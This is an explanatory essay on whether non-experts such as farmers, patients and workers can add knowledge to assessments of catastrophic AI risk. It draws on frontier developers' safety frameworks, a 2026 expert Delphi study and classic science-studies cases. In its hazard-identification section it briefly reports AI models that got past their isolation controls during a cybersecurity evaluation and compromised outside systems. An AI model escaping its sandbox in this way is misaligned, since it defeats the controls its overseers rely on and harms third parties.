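# Lay knowledge and public deliberation in the assessment of catastrophic AI risk

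## What goes into an assessment of catastrophic AI risk, and who counts as a non-expert?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause or enable harm on the scale of mass death, societal breakdown or permanent loss of human control. The people who assess it are almost all AI developers, specialists who test the developers' models, forecasters or policy analysts. Those who consult the wider public usually ask about preferences, such as how worried people are or how much risk they would tolerate. Researchers and others dispute whether people outside these professions also know anything that would change an assessment.

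Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how people make, use and dispute scientific knowledge, have documented cases in which farmers, patients, workers or residents knew something that changed an expert risk assessment. They call this lay knowledge, meaning what people without formal credentials in a field know about a hazard, usually from living with it. People who think non-experts might have something to add to assessments of AI risk cite these cases. Sceptics can cite *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, which observed that airline safety improved over long periods although few citizens understood the technology. Much of the evidence about dangerous AI also comes from laboratory tests that outsiders cannot run, and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. But *Open Problems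 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the harms emerge outside the laboratory, only once other organisations have built a model into their products and put it to use at scale.

### The five steps of a risk assessment

Professions divide risk assessment in different ways, but five steps are enough to discuss who can contribute what. As an example, this section uses the possibility that an AI system able to find and exploit software flaws brings down a large electricity grid for weeks.

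The first step is framing, which means choosing what question to assess and what to leave out. An analyst could ask how much the system helps an attacker, or how long a region can manage without power, and each question calls for different evidence. A sound study can still mislead through its framing. The National Research Council gave the example of research on drunk driving, where concentrating on drivers' behaviour draws attention away from the equally important design of cars and roads.

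The next step is hazard identification, which means listing what could go wrong. A criminal gang or a hostile state might use the system to attack the grid. A utility's own AI tool might send a wrong command. Or the system might break out of a test and attack something its developers never pointed it at. This last hazard has already happened. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

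Exposure is who or what the hazard could reach, and vulnerability is how badly they would be harmed. For the grid, assessing these means finding out which utilities run insecure software with weak access controls, and whether anyone has paid for maintenance and recovery. OpenAI lists these weaknesses among cybersecurity's decades-old problems. Assessors also need to know how long the hospitals' generators would last.

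Likelihood is the probability of the harm over a stated period. Analysts often break it into a chain of events. Suppose, for illustration, that they put the chance of a serious attempt to attack the grid within five years at 20%, the chance that such an attempt succeeds at 10%, and the chance that a successful attack causes a blackout lasting weeks at 5%. The product is one in a thousand. If a grid engineer then points out that the utility keeps no spare transformers, and the analysts raise the last figure to 25%, the product rises to one in two hundred. The engineer has contributed a fact, not a preference, and may know nothing about AI.

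The last step is to decide whether a risk of one in two hundred is acceptable given the system's benefits. Some organisations settle this in advance by setting a risk threshold, a level of risk above which they judge an activity unacceptable.

### How developers carry out these steps in 2026

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, work mainly from safety frameworks. These are published policies in which a company commits to test for certain dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards when a model reaches a given level. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even in well-defended systems.

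This is an important finding about a hazard, but it leaves open which grids are exposed, who might attack them and how long the power would stay off. Ziosi and colleagues make the more general point that developers use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas older safety-critical industries combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A capability threshold can show that harm is possible while leaving out much of what determines how likely it is.

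Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold comes from capability evaluations, such as testing whether it can break into a simulated network. Ziosi and colleagues find problems with these tests too. Testers may underestimate a model because they give it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a task can change the result. Most tests examine one model in isolation, and few involve representative numbers of human participants. Even a flawless test would measure only what the model can do, so analysts would still need a way to estimate the harm that could result.

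A safety case is meant to supply the connecting argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It treats them as a goal, since AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. For now the company relies on layers of protection, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. Some outside evaluators now work inside the company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes the arrangements.

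Developers do not give the five steps equal attention. Ziosi and colleagues observe that when developers list hazards, they concentrate on what models can do and how models tend to behave, and look less systematically at the settings in which people will use them. Formal standards are broader. Under an IEEE standard on the effects of AI on well-being, for example, organisations assessing driverless cars consider taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers and pedestrians. But methods for involving such people systematically remain limited or little used. The review classes this as a shortcoming of implementation, meaning that the principle is agreed but has not been put into practice.

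### Asking the experts: the 2026 Delphi study

When data are sparse, as they are for any unprecedented catastrophe, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgments into estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large recent example, a Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the panel completed all of them.

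The researchers recruited experts by direct invitation, nominations from participants, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. They are known to have invited 826 people directly or after a nomination, and a fifth of those took part. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant AI research, safety, government, policy or university role, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Each expert rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. To rate a risk's severity over the following five years, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms.

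The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments add no further AI-specific precautions.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, 2025–2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
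| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Assuming "pragmatic" precautions, it still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

The order of the top five deserves little weight, since the averages barely differ. The list would also have been different if it had ranked risks by the chance of catastrophe instead of average severity. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, at about 17%. That is higher than its figure for false information, yet misalignment missed the top five.

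The percentages are best read as a record of what this group believes. The definition includes a loss of $100 billion, which is grave but well short of societal breakdown. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They add that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record.

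The panel judged AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. Of 14 economic sectors, it rated farming and hospitality among the less vulnerable. Panellists qualified through their work on AI, so a farm manager or a hospital engineer could not have qualified by knowing a farm or a hospital. Saeri and colleagues regard the panel's disagreements about vulnerability as largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle settle them. People who did not qualify for the panel may have some of that evidence.

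### Three kinds of non-expert

Organisers of public participation have an old adage, "involve the public early and often". The National Research Council agreed with it but pointed out that it leaves "the public" undefined. In debates about AI, the term covers at least three groups, which have quite different things to offer.

People affected by a system are those who use it or on whom others use it, such as a benefit claimant whose case an algorithm sorts, a warehouse worker whose shifts it sets, or a teenager who confides in a chatbot. They can know how the system behaves outside a test, what people do with it and which safeguards fail. According to the National Research Council, knowledge of local conditions can serve as a check on whether the assumptions in a technical analysis are reasonable. A global disaster would affect almost everyone, but people gain this knowledge through contact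 with the system or something like it, not merely by being at risk.

Practitioners in other fields count as non-experts only because their expertise is not in AI. Grid operators, nurses, farmers and bank fraud investigators have practitioner knowledge, which they gain by doing their jobs and which is often unwritten. An operator may know that the control room shares one password because the official login is too slow in an emergency, or that the backup generator passes its monthly test but has never carried a full load. Such facts help assessors judge vulnerability, which in turn affects likelihood. But the operator may have no idea what next year's AI models will be able to do.

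Citizens chosen by lot are a third group. The organisers of a citizens' panel select ordinary people to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. By design, most of them will have no special contact with the hazard. They can ask questions that specialists have stopped asking, say which consequences matter to them and, after listening to both sides, judge whether an argument holds together. They can therefore most plausibly help to frame the assessment and judge what is acceptable. Whether they can also say anything useful about likelihood needs to be tested.

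One person can belong to all three groups, such as a nurse who uses an AI triage tool at work and is invited to join a panel. But evidence about one group does not carry over to another. A grid engineer's correction to a model of blackouts does not show that a random sample of voters could have made it, and we should not ignore the engineer because a random sample does badly on questions about AI. Renn and Schweizer (2008), in *Inclusive Risk Governance*, argue for involving people who can contribute the relevant knowledge. Following that principle would mean inviting different people for each of the five steps.

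### Why involve them at all?

Around 1990, Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, sorted the reasons for public participation in decisions about risk into three kinds, and writers on the subject have used his scheme ever since. The normative reason is that participation is right, because a government should have the consent of the governed and people are entitled to a say in what endangers them. The instrumental reason is that participation helps to achieve something else, such as public trust or, in Webler and Tuler's example from *How To Do Environmental Decision Making* (1998), avoiding expensive lawsuits. The substantive reason is that participants bring knowledge that specialists might miss, which makes the assessment more accurate.

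Only the substantive reason is about knowledge. The normative reason would hold even if the public had nothing to add to the facts. A consultation held for the instrumental reason can succeed even when the public is mistaken, since it may calm a dispute without improving any estimate. A developer could have excellent normative and instrumental reasons for convening a citizens' panel and learn nothing from it about the probability of a catastrophe.

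Webler and Tuler add that opponents of participation argue on the same three grounds. They may say that accountable officials should decide, that consultation adds cost and delay, or that lay people will introduce errors. Only the last objection directly counters the substantive reason for participation.

A well-known defence of lay judgment shows how easy it is to confuse different reasons for taking it seriously. Fiorino (1989), in *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, considered people who worry more about a hazardous waste site in their neighbourhood than about radon, a radioactive gas, in their homes, although the radon is the greater danger. He argued that they were not irrational but were applying other criteria, such as who imposed the risk, whether it was fairly distributed and whether the institutions in charge deserved trust. Their judgments were "not inferior, but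 different". That may well be right, but it is a defence of the residents' values. The experts were correct about the size of the two dangers, and Fiorino's argument does not depend on their being wrong.

Values and facts are hard to keep apart in practice. Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), argued that public values matter for more than the questions experts leave unsettled, because values often bear on how analysts design a study and what they assume. A resident who challenges an assumption may be making both a moral point and a factual one, and the factual one can still be checked.

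Stern (1998), in *Understanding Understanding Risk and Moving Forward*, makes a more general argument for the substantive reason. He wrote that science alone cannot supply all the necessary knowledge in time when the outcomes are of many kinds, the science is uncertain, values conflict, people distrust the available analyses and the decision cannot wait. Frontier AI fits much of that description. But the argument shows only that specialists will leave a gap, not that anyone else can fill it. Bradbury (1998), in *Expanding the Rationale for Analysis and Deliberation*, was sympathetic to the National Research Council's report but agreed with a critic that it had not fully explained how involving citizens makes for better science. Supporting the substantive reason requires cases in which outsiders added a hazard, corrected an assumption or moved an estimate, and proved to be right.

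## When has lay or practitioner knowledge corrected an expert risk assessment?

STS researchers most often cite the case of sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Government scientists made several mistakes about the fallout there, and the farmers were right about some of them, but not all. Sociologists have also studied farmworkers who sprayed a weedkiller, parents in a town with a high rate of childhood leukaemia, AIDS activists and Newfoundland fishers. They chose these cases because the lay people turned out to be at least partly right, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often lay warnings prove correct.

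### Sheep farmers and the Chernobyl fallout

Thunderstorms in the first week of May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto the British uplands. Politicians and scientists at first dismissed the effects as negligible. But on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the open hills above the farms, with 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram, above the official limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks. Hill farmers could tolerate that because hardly any of their lambs are ready to sell before late August. Across the UK the restrictions covered more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet,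 2026).

The three-week forecast was wrong because it assumed that the lambs would take in no more caesium. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and its concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days if they eat no more of it. A lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would then be down to about 450 after three weeks. The scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium and keep it out of the new grass, as happens in the lowland clay where researchers had studied it. But upland soil is mostly acidic and peaty, and caesium stays mobile in it, so plant roots took it up and the sheep ate it again. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

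The farmers did not spot this mistake. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on more than 50 interviews with farmers, officials, scientists and others. It reports that the error came to light only over the next two years, as contamination stayed high and scientists looked for the reason. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem at the time and had warned the government, but that official advisers, who approached the matter as physicists would, ignored them. Wynne left that claim for further research. If it is true, ecologists rather than farmers had the knowledge that would have corrected the forecast.

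Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs a little longer on the valley pastures, which were cleaner than the fells, until the caesium had fallen. The farmers knew that hill farms have too little valley grass for this. They normally bring lambs down for about three weeks of fattening and then sell them, which frees the grass for the next batch. One told Wynne's team that a valley full of waiting lambs would be "reduced to a desert in days", and others pointed out that the breeding ewes and next year's lambs would suffer. One official expected contamination to drop once the sheep were eating bought-in feed such as straw, but the farmers had never known sheep to eat straw. Some farmers followed the advice anyway and lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

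The farmers' best claim to have corrected the science itself comes from a field trial. Scientists tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the fells would reduce contamination. They treated several plots with different amounts, left others untreated, and fenced sheep into them. Farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead. Wynne writes that they later quietly abandoned the trials for the reasons the farmers had given. In their own paper, which Wynne discusses in a note, the scientists accept that the sheep lost weight but suggest that the bentonite may have caused it. The sheep on the untreated plots were fenced in without bentonite, so their condition could help settle the question, but Wynne does not report it. The farmers' prediction came true,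 although the evidence for their explanation is weaker than Wynne's main text suggests.

The farmers' suspicions about Sellafield are harder to judge. This nuclear reprocessing complex stands on the coast below the fells. In 1957 a reactor on the site, then known as Windscale, caught fire and spread caesium over much the same hills. In September 1986 the ministry narrowed the Cumbrian restrictions to a crescent of 150 farms close to the plant, and many farmers concluded that the contamination was older than Chernobyl. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises as fallout ages. It was about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield. For a year or more, government scientists told public meetings that the ratio in the deposits clearly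 matched Chernobyl's. They later conceded that only about half the caesium came from there. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

Farmers were therefore right that some of the caesium "was here before", though some wrongly claimed that none of it came from the Soviet Union. Wynne does not say how much of the older half came from Windscale and how much from weapons tests. The farmers' reasons varied in quality. One had noticed that the worst spots lay where steam from the cooling towers met the hillside. Many pointed out that the authorities had been secretive about the 1957 fire and had already been wrong twice in 1986, first about whether there would be any effects and then about how long the ban would last. This record was a fair reason to doubt officials, but weak evidence of where the caesium came from.

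The farmers' most useful contribution was asking the ministry for its measurements of caesium on the fell tops before the accident. Officials referred them first to a document with only later data, and then to figures for the coastal strip. Nisbet confirms that nobody had taken measurements in the nearby uplands. Without those measurements, the ministry could not show that the hills had been clean before the accident.

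Nisbet reports that the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by about 90% by August 1990 but then hardly changed for a decade. In 1997 specialists from the National Radiological Protection Board, a public body, asked farmers and others about alternatives, such as giving sheep a compound that stops the gut absorbing caesium. The farmers or other groups rejected many of the ideas because they would have damaged the reputation of upland lamb as a natural product, harmed protected landscapes or been too expensive. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012, 26 years after the ministry announced a three-week ban.

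The agency did so largely because it had changed how it measured the risk. For 26 years inspectors had checked whether each sheep was above or below 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. The agency now estimated the radiation dose to the people most exposed through eating the lamb, which was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1 millisievert. Guidance from an international body of radiation specialists prompted the change. Farmers had long asked how much longer the restrictions would last, but Nisbet does not credit them with the new measure.

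Nisbet and Wynne agree about the early years, including the clay-soil assumption, the unqualified reassurances, the officials who ignored what farmers knew about grazing, and the distrust that followed. Nisbet takes much of this from Wynne, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. She mentions neither the fenced sheep nor the finding that half the caesium came from sources other than Chernobyl. Wynne reports over 4,000 restricted farms and Nisbet about 9,000, perhaps because they are counting at different dates.

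Wynne and Nisbet differ most about how watching the tests affected farmers. In Wynne's account, it made the scientists less credible. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed, but only three failed when the inspector retested them. Nisbet writes that farmers gained confidence and dignity from helping with the measurements and discussing the results. Both may be right about different years. Wynne wrote while the grievance was fresh. Nisbet covers the whole period, but she also co-wrote the report on the 1997 consultation, so she is partly describing her own work.

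### Farmworkers and the weedkiller 2,4,5-T

British farmworkers had raised a similar objection a few years earlier. They and forestry workers used the herbicide 2,4,5-T to kill brambles and scrub. The herbicide was also an ingredient of Agent Orange, the defoliant US forces sprayed in Vietnam, and was contaminated during manufacture with small amounts of a highly toxic dioxin. The Advisory Committee on Pesticides, a group of scientists who advised the UK government, reviewed the evidence several times and concluded that the herbicide was safe if used in the recommended way and for the recommended purposes.

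The sociologist Alan Irwin describes in *Citizen Science* (1995) how the farmworkers' union challenged this conclusion around 1980. Its members knew from experience that some drums arrived with the instructions missing or illegible, that employers did not always supply protective clothing, and that the clothing could be unbearable in hot weather. Workers might also have to spray on windy days, far from anywhere to wash, because their employer wanted the job finished. The union also asked members about their health, and collected reports of illness, miscarriages and birth defects in families exposed to the spray.

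The committee examined the reports and found no sound evidence that the herbicide was to blame. It had a reasonable case, since miscarriages are common and a union that asks thousands of members about them will hear of some whether or not the spray is harmful. But the workers' point about conditions did not depend on proving that anyone had been injured. The committee had found the herbicide safe when used as instructed. To conclude that farmworkers were safe, it also had to assume that they could follow the instructions, and the farmworkers knew more about that than the toxicologists did.

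Later decisions elsewhere supported the union's caution more than its medical claims. The US Environmental Protection Agency suspended many uses of 2,4,5-T in 1979 and ended the rest in 1985. In 1997 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the dioxin as a human carcinogen. None of these decisions shows that spraying caused the miscarriages in the union's files.

### The Woburn leukaemia cluster

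Anne Anderson's son Jimmy developed leukaemia in 1972 in Woburn, a small industrial city near Boston. She kept meeting other local families with the same diagnosis, at the hospital and in the shops, and began to suspect the tap water, which smelled and tasted bad. Officials saw no reason to test the water based on her suspicion, and Jimmy's doctor doubted she was right. In 1979, after police found barrels of industrial waste on nearby land, the state tested two of the city's wells. It closed both wells after finding high levels of industrial solvents, chiefly trichloroethylene, which turned out not to have come from the barrels.

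Anderson and her minister then appealed for other families to come forward and plotted the cases on a map. Several were within a few streets of each other. Phil Brown and Edwin Mikkelsen describe the investigation in *No Safe Place* (1990), and Brown calls this kind of work "popular epidemiology". The state health department confirmed in 1981 that Woburn had an excess of childhood leukaemia, with 12 cases in a decade compared with an expected total of about five, but it found no evidence connecting them with the water.

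An excess of that size can arise by chance somewhere in a large country, and people who draw a map after noticing a cluster will find one. The residents needed to compare households that had received water from the two wells with households that had not. Two Harvard biostatisticians, Marvin Zelen and Stephen Lagakos, agreed to help. Local volunteers telephoned about 5,000 households to ask about pregnancies and children's health, and the researchers used a state engineering study to work out which homes had received the water. In 1984 they reported that leukaemia, deaths around the time of birth and some birth defects were more common where homes had received more of the water. Critics objected that the volunteers had a stake in the result and that the researchers had grouped the birth defects in a questionable way.

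The state health department re-examined the question in the 1990s and estimated that the odds of leukaemia were about eight times as high for children whose mothers had probably drunk the water while pregnant. However, it had only 19 cases, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 95, which is compatible with no effect. The risk appeared to rise with the amount of contaminated water that reached the home during pregnancy, which is evidence for the residents' view. The department found no link with water that the children drank themselves. Anderson was right that there were too many cases and that the water was contaminated, and she may well have been right that the water caused the leukaemia.

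### AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

Many participants in the AIDS drug trials of the 1980s were breaking the rules, and other patients knew it before the researchers did. In the standard design, patients were randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Investigators preferred participants who took no other medicines, and often excluded those who did, because it is hard to tell which drug is helping a patient who takes several.

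People joined early AIDS drug trials because they wanted treatment for a disease that was then almost always fatal. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes participants who took their capsules to chemists for analysis, pooled their pills with other participants so that everyone would get some of the drug, and secretly took forbidden medicines. Activists in groups such as ACT UP knew about this because they and their friends were the participants. These practices could badly distort a trial's results. Suppose a drug cuts the one-year death rate from 40% to 20%. If half the placebo group secretly obtain it, the death rate in that group falls to 30%, and the trial shows only half the true benefit.

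The activists proposed letting trial participants take other medicines, especially those that prevent infections, and admitting a wider range of patients. They also wanted researchers to compare treatments with each other where possible, instead of with a placebo, so that participants had less reason to cheat. Community doctors had already begun running trials like these. In 1989 the US Food and Drug Administration relied on such trials when it approved an inhaled form of pentamidine to prevent a pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. The following year a group of prominent biostatisticians accepted several of the activists' arguments in their published recommendations for AIDS trials. Some statisticians had long preferred trials that resembled ordinary medical practice, so the activists were partly adding evidence to one side of an existing dispute among experts.

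The activists were right about how trial participants behaved, but that gave them no special insight into which drugs worked. Many campaigned for access to dextran sulphate, which researchers later found the body hardly absorbs when it is taken by mouth. Activists had also pressed for earlier and wider use of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug. In 1993 a large European trial reported that people who started AZT before they had symptoms gained no lasting benefit. By then some of the activists who had fought for faster approval were asking for longer and larger trials.

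### Newfoundland's inshore fishers and the collapse of the cod

Inshore fishers in Newfoundland complained for most of the 1980s that the Canadian government was overestimating the stock of northern cod. In 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put 30,000 people out of work, as Owens recalls in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* The department responsible did not place the stock in its "healthy zone" again until June 2026, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). The new commercial quota is 59,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of the 266,000 tonnes that Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* gives as the 1988 limit. This case ended in the clearest disaster of the five, but the fishers were only partly right, though on an important point.

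Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and excluded most foreign trawlers. Scientists at the Department of Fisheries and Oceans then had to advise on quotas that would let the cod stock rebuild. They wanted boats to take about a fifth of the catchable cod each year, so they had to estimate how many there were from research vessel surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers offshore. They reasoned that if an hour's trawling brought up twice as many fish as before, there were probably twice as many in the sea.

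Inshore fishers worked from small boats with traps, nets and lines, and waited for the cod to come to the coast each summer. Their landings fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 116,000 to 252,000. Finlayson (1991), in *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis*, reports that the inshore fishers were catching unusually large numbers of small fish. They had also noticed that the total quota almost doubled between 1978 and 1983, although the combined fleets had never filled it. The department responded in 1983 with a question-and-answer pamphlet. It put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes, which "should provide good catches inshore", and listed natural reasons why cod might be scarce near the coast. By 1986 the department had reduced its estimate for 1982 to about 1.1 million tonnes.

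Department scientists had practical reasons for leaving the inshore fishery out of their calculations, since it consisted of thousands of boats in hundreds of harbours, with many kinds of gear. Some scientists also thought little of the fishers. Sandy Sandeman, who had directed the department's science branch in Newfoundland until 1986, told Finlayson that most of the fishers' comments were self-serving and confined to their own stretch of coast. The fishers did have an interest in the outcome, since they competed with the trawlers for the same fish and wanted the trawlers' quotas cut.

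Henry Lear, a department biologist, had grown up fishing with his father and grandfather. In about 1986 he and his colleagues recommended adding inshore catch and effort data to the assessments, and he believed half a dozen fishers in each main harbour could supply enough. He also described how his family had moved their lines up or down the slope of the seabed according to the previous day's wind, because the wind shifted the warm water and the cod moved with it. Lear called such knowledge extremely valuable but admitted that he had no idea how to quantify it.

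By 1989, with two more years of data and a better method, the department found that it might have overestimated the stock by as much as a factor of two. The government appointed a panel to investigate. The panel's report, Harris (1990), *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, concluded that the rate of fishing since 1977 had been at least double what the department intended. The panel thought that scientists less committed to their own strategy might have treated the inshore fishers' scepticism as a "warning flag". But the panel also underestimated the danger, seeing no immediate threat to the stock's survival. Even after the stock had shrunk by about 10% in 1989 and 1990, U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* predicted that it would grow again if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes, because the fish born in 1986 and 1987 seemed plentiful.

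The inshore fishers were therefore right that the official estimates were too high and that the trawlers were taking too much. But their poor catches may not have been good evidence of this. In *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, Murphy and Shelton (1997) report later estimates in which the stock grew by 60% between 1980 and 1985, when the fishers were most worried. They attribute the bad inshore seasons to the small numbers of cod born in 1976 and 1977, and note that catches recovered when larger generations grew up. Jake Rice, who led the department's research on cod and similar species, told Finlayson in 1990 that the stock had recently dropped by 15 to 20%, yet the department expected the inshore fishery to have perhaps its best year in two decades. Murphy and Shelton worked for the department and were defending its scientists against outside critics, so their account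 is not neutral. But if they and Rice are correct, an assessor who had relied on inshore landings would have been too pessimistic about the stock in the early 1980s and too optimistic by 1990.

Landings also depend on fishing effort, which the inshore fishers knew about too. In *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, their reports imply that catch rates fell by 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets between 1980 and 1991. Over the same years they used bigger traps and finer mesh and left their nets in the water longer. The extra effort would have helped keep landings up as cod became harder to find. A logbook scheme like the one Lear had in mind could have recorded effort and catch while there was still time to act. But the fishers' records would have needed checking, since the same study suggests that their unreported catches may have tripled by the end of the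 decade.

Offshore practitioners had the opposite impression. In February 1990 William Cox, a trawler captain with about 14 years' experience, told a newspaper that there were more northern cod than eight years earlier, and that he had recently steamed over a school eight miles long. He may have described what he saw accurately, because as the stock shrank, the remaining cod gathered in dense concentrations in a small area, and trawlers that found them could keep filling their nets. Department scientists who used trawler catch rates were relying on the same misleading experience. Murphy and Shelton found that those rates rose from 1988 to 1990 while the stock was falling.

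### What the lay knowledge corrected

The table sorts the main contributions by what was wrong with the assessment and by the step they bore on.

| Who | What they pointed out | What was wrong | Step | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbrian farmers | Valley grass is scarce, and fenced hill sheep lose condition | False assumption about real conditions | Exposure, and the choice of precautions | Officials and scientists ignored them |
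| Cumbrian farmers | The ministry had no fell-top measurements from before 1986 | Missing data | Exposure | Officials supplied data for other places and dates |
| Farmworkers | Users often could not follow the safety instructions | False assumption about real conditions, and the wrong question | Exposure and framing | The committee kept its conclusion |
| Woburn families | Leukaemia cases were clustered, and the water might be the cause | Missed hazard | Hazard identification | The state investigated, and Harvard researchers ran a joint study |
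| AIDS activists | Participants were sharing pills and taking other drugs | False assumption about real conditions, and the wrong question | Likelihood and framing | Researchers and regulators changed some of their rules |
| Inshore fishers | Cod near the coast were fewer and smaller | Missing data | Likelihood | The department blamed natural variation |

The experts most often went wrong by making false assumptions about real conditions. In each of these cases they knew their chemistry or statistics but had assumed something about a farm or a patient's life that people with direct experience could see was untrue. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans would call some of these people specialists without certificates. The farmworkers and AIDS activists also showed that the experts had asked the wrong question. The pesticides committee had asked whether 2,4,5-T was safe when used as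 instructed, but the workers wanted to know whether it was safe for them.

Missing data and missed hazards usually took longer to resolve, because a report from one place is not enough to establish a problem. The Woburn families needed statisticians to test their suspicion. Nobody tested the inshore fishers' reports in time, and the department eventually corrected its estimate from its own figures. None of these groups produced a better probability than the experts had, but they supplied facts that should have changed the experts' estimates.

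Only some of these corrections changed anything at the time, and which ones did depended partly on whether the experts needed lay people's cooperation, not just on the evidence. The farmers' warning about fenced sheep was specific and easy to check, but the scientists could ignore it because they needed only the sheep. By contrast, researchers could not run an AIDS trial without the patients' cooperation.

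## When does experience amount to expertise, and when does it mislead?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) argued that the case of the Cumbrian sheep farmers involved two groups of specialists, one of which had no formal qualifications. They disagreed with many of their colleagues in STS, who often cited the case as proof that the public has expertise that scientists lack. The disagreement affects who should take part in a technical assessment. Any citizen might help if expertise is spread through the public, but if only some people have it, somebody has to identify them.

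### The problem of extension

Collins and Evans accepted two findings from STS research since the 1970s, that governments often have to decide before scientists agree and that people with formal qualifications do not hold all the relevant knowledge. Their colleagues had used these findings to argue for wider participation in technical decisions but had never said where it should stop, which Collins and Evans called the problem of extension. Some sociologists held that we can tell who the experts were only after a dispute is over, but a minister may need advice before then. Collins and Evans therefore treated expertise as real, something a person can have or lack whatever other people think.

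Collins and Evans drew their categories of expertise from their own fieldwork. A sociologist who sets out to study gravitational-wave physicists starts with no expertise. After spending enough time with them, she may acquire interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the physics fluently without being able to do it. Contributory expertise is the ability to add to the field's work. Few sociologists reach that level in the sciences they study, but a person can reach it without a degree.

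Experience alone does not make someone an expert. Collins and Evans give the example of lying in bed in the morning, which anyone can do as well at the first attempt as someone who has done it for years. Astrologers have a skill that takes years to learn, but it has no connection with what the specialists on a technical question know. The farmers' knowledge of sheep and fells took a long time to acquire and was continuous with what the ministry's scientists knew. To separate this knowledge from the farmers' rights as owners, Collins and Evans imagined a group of London financiers buying the farms just before Chernobyl and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained a right to be consulted about the sheep, but the farmers would still have been the people to ask about looking after them.

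Collins and Evans count a scientist with no experience in the relevant specialism as an ordinary member of the public. By that standard, an AI researcher has no special authority on how long a hospital's generators would last.

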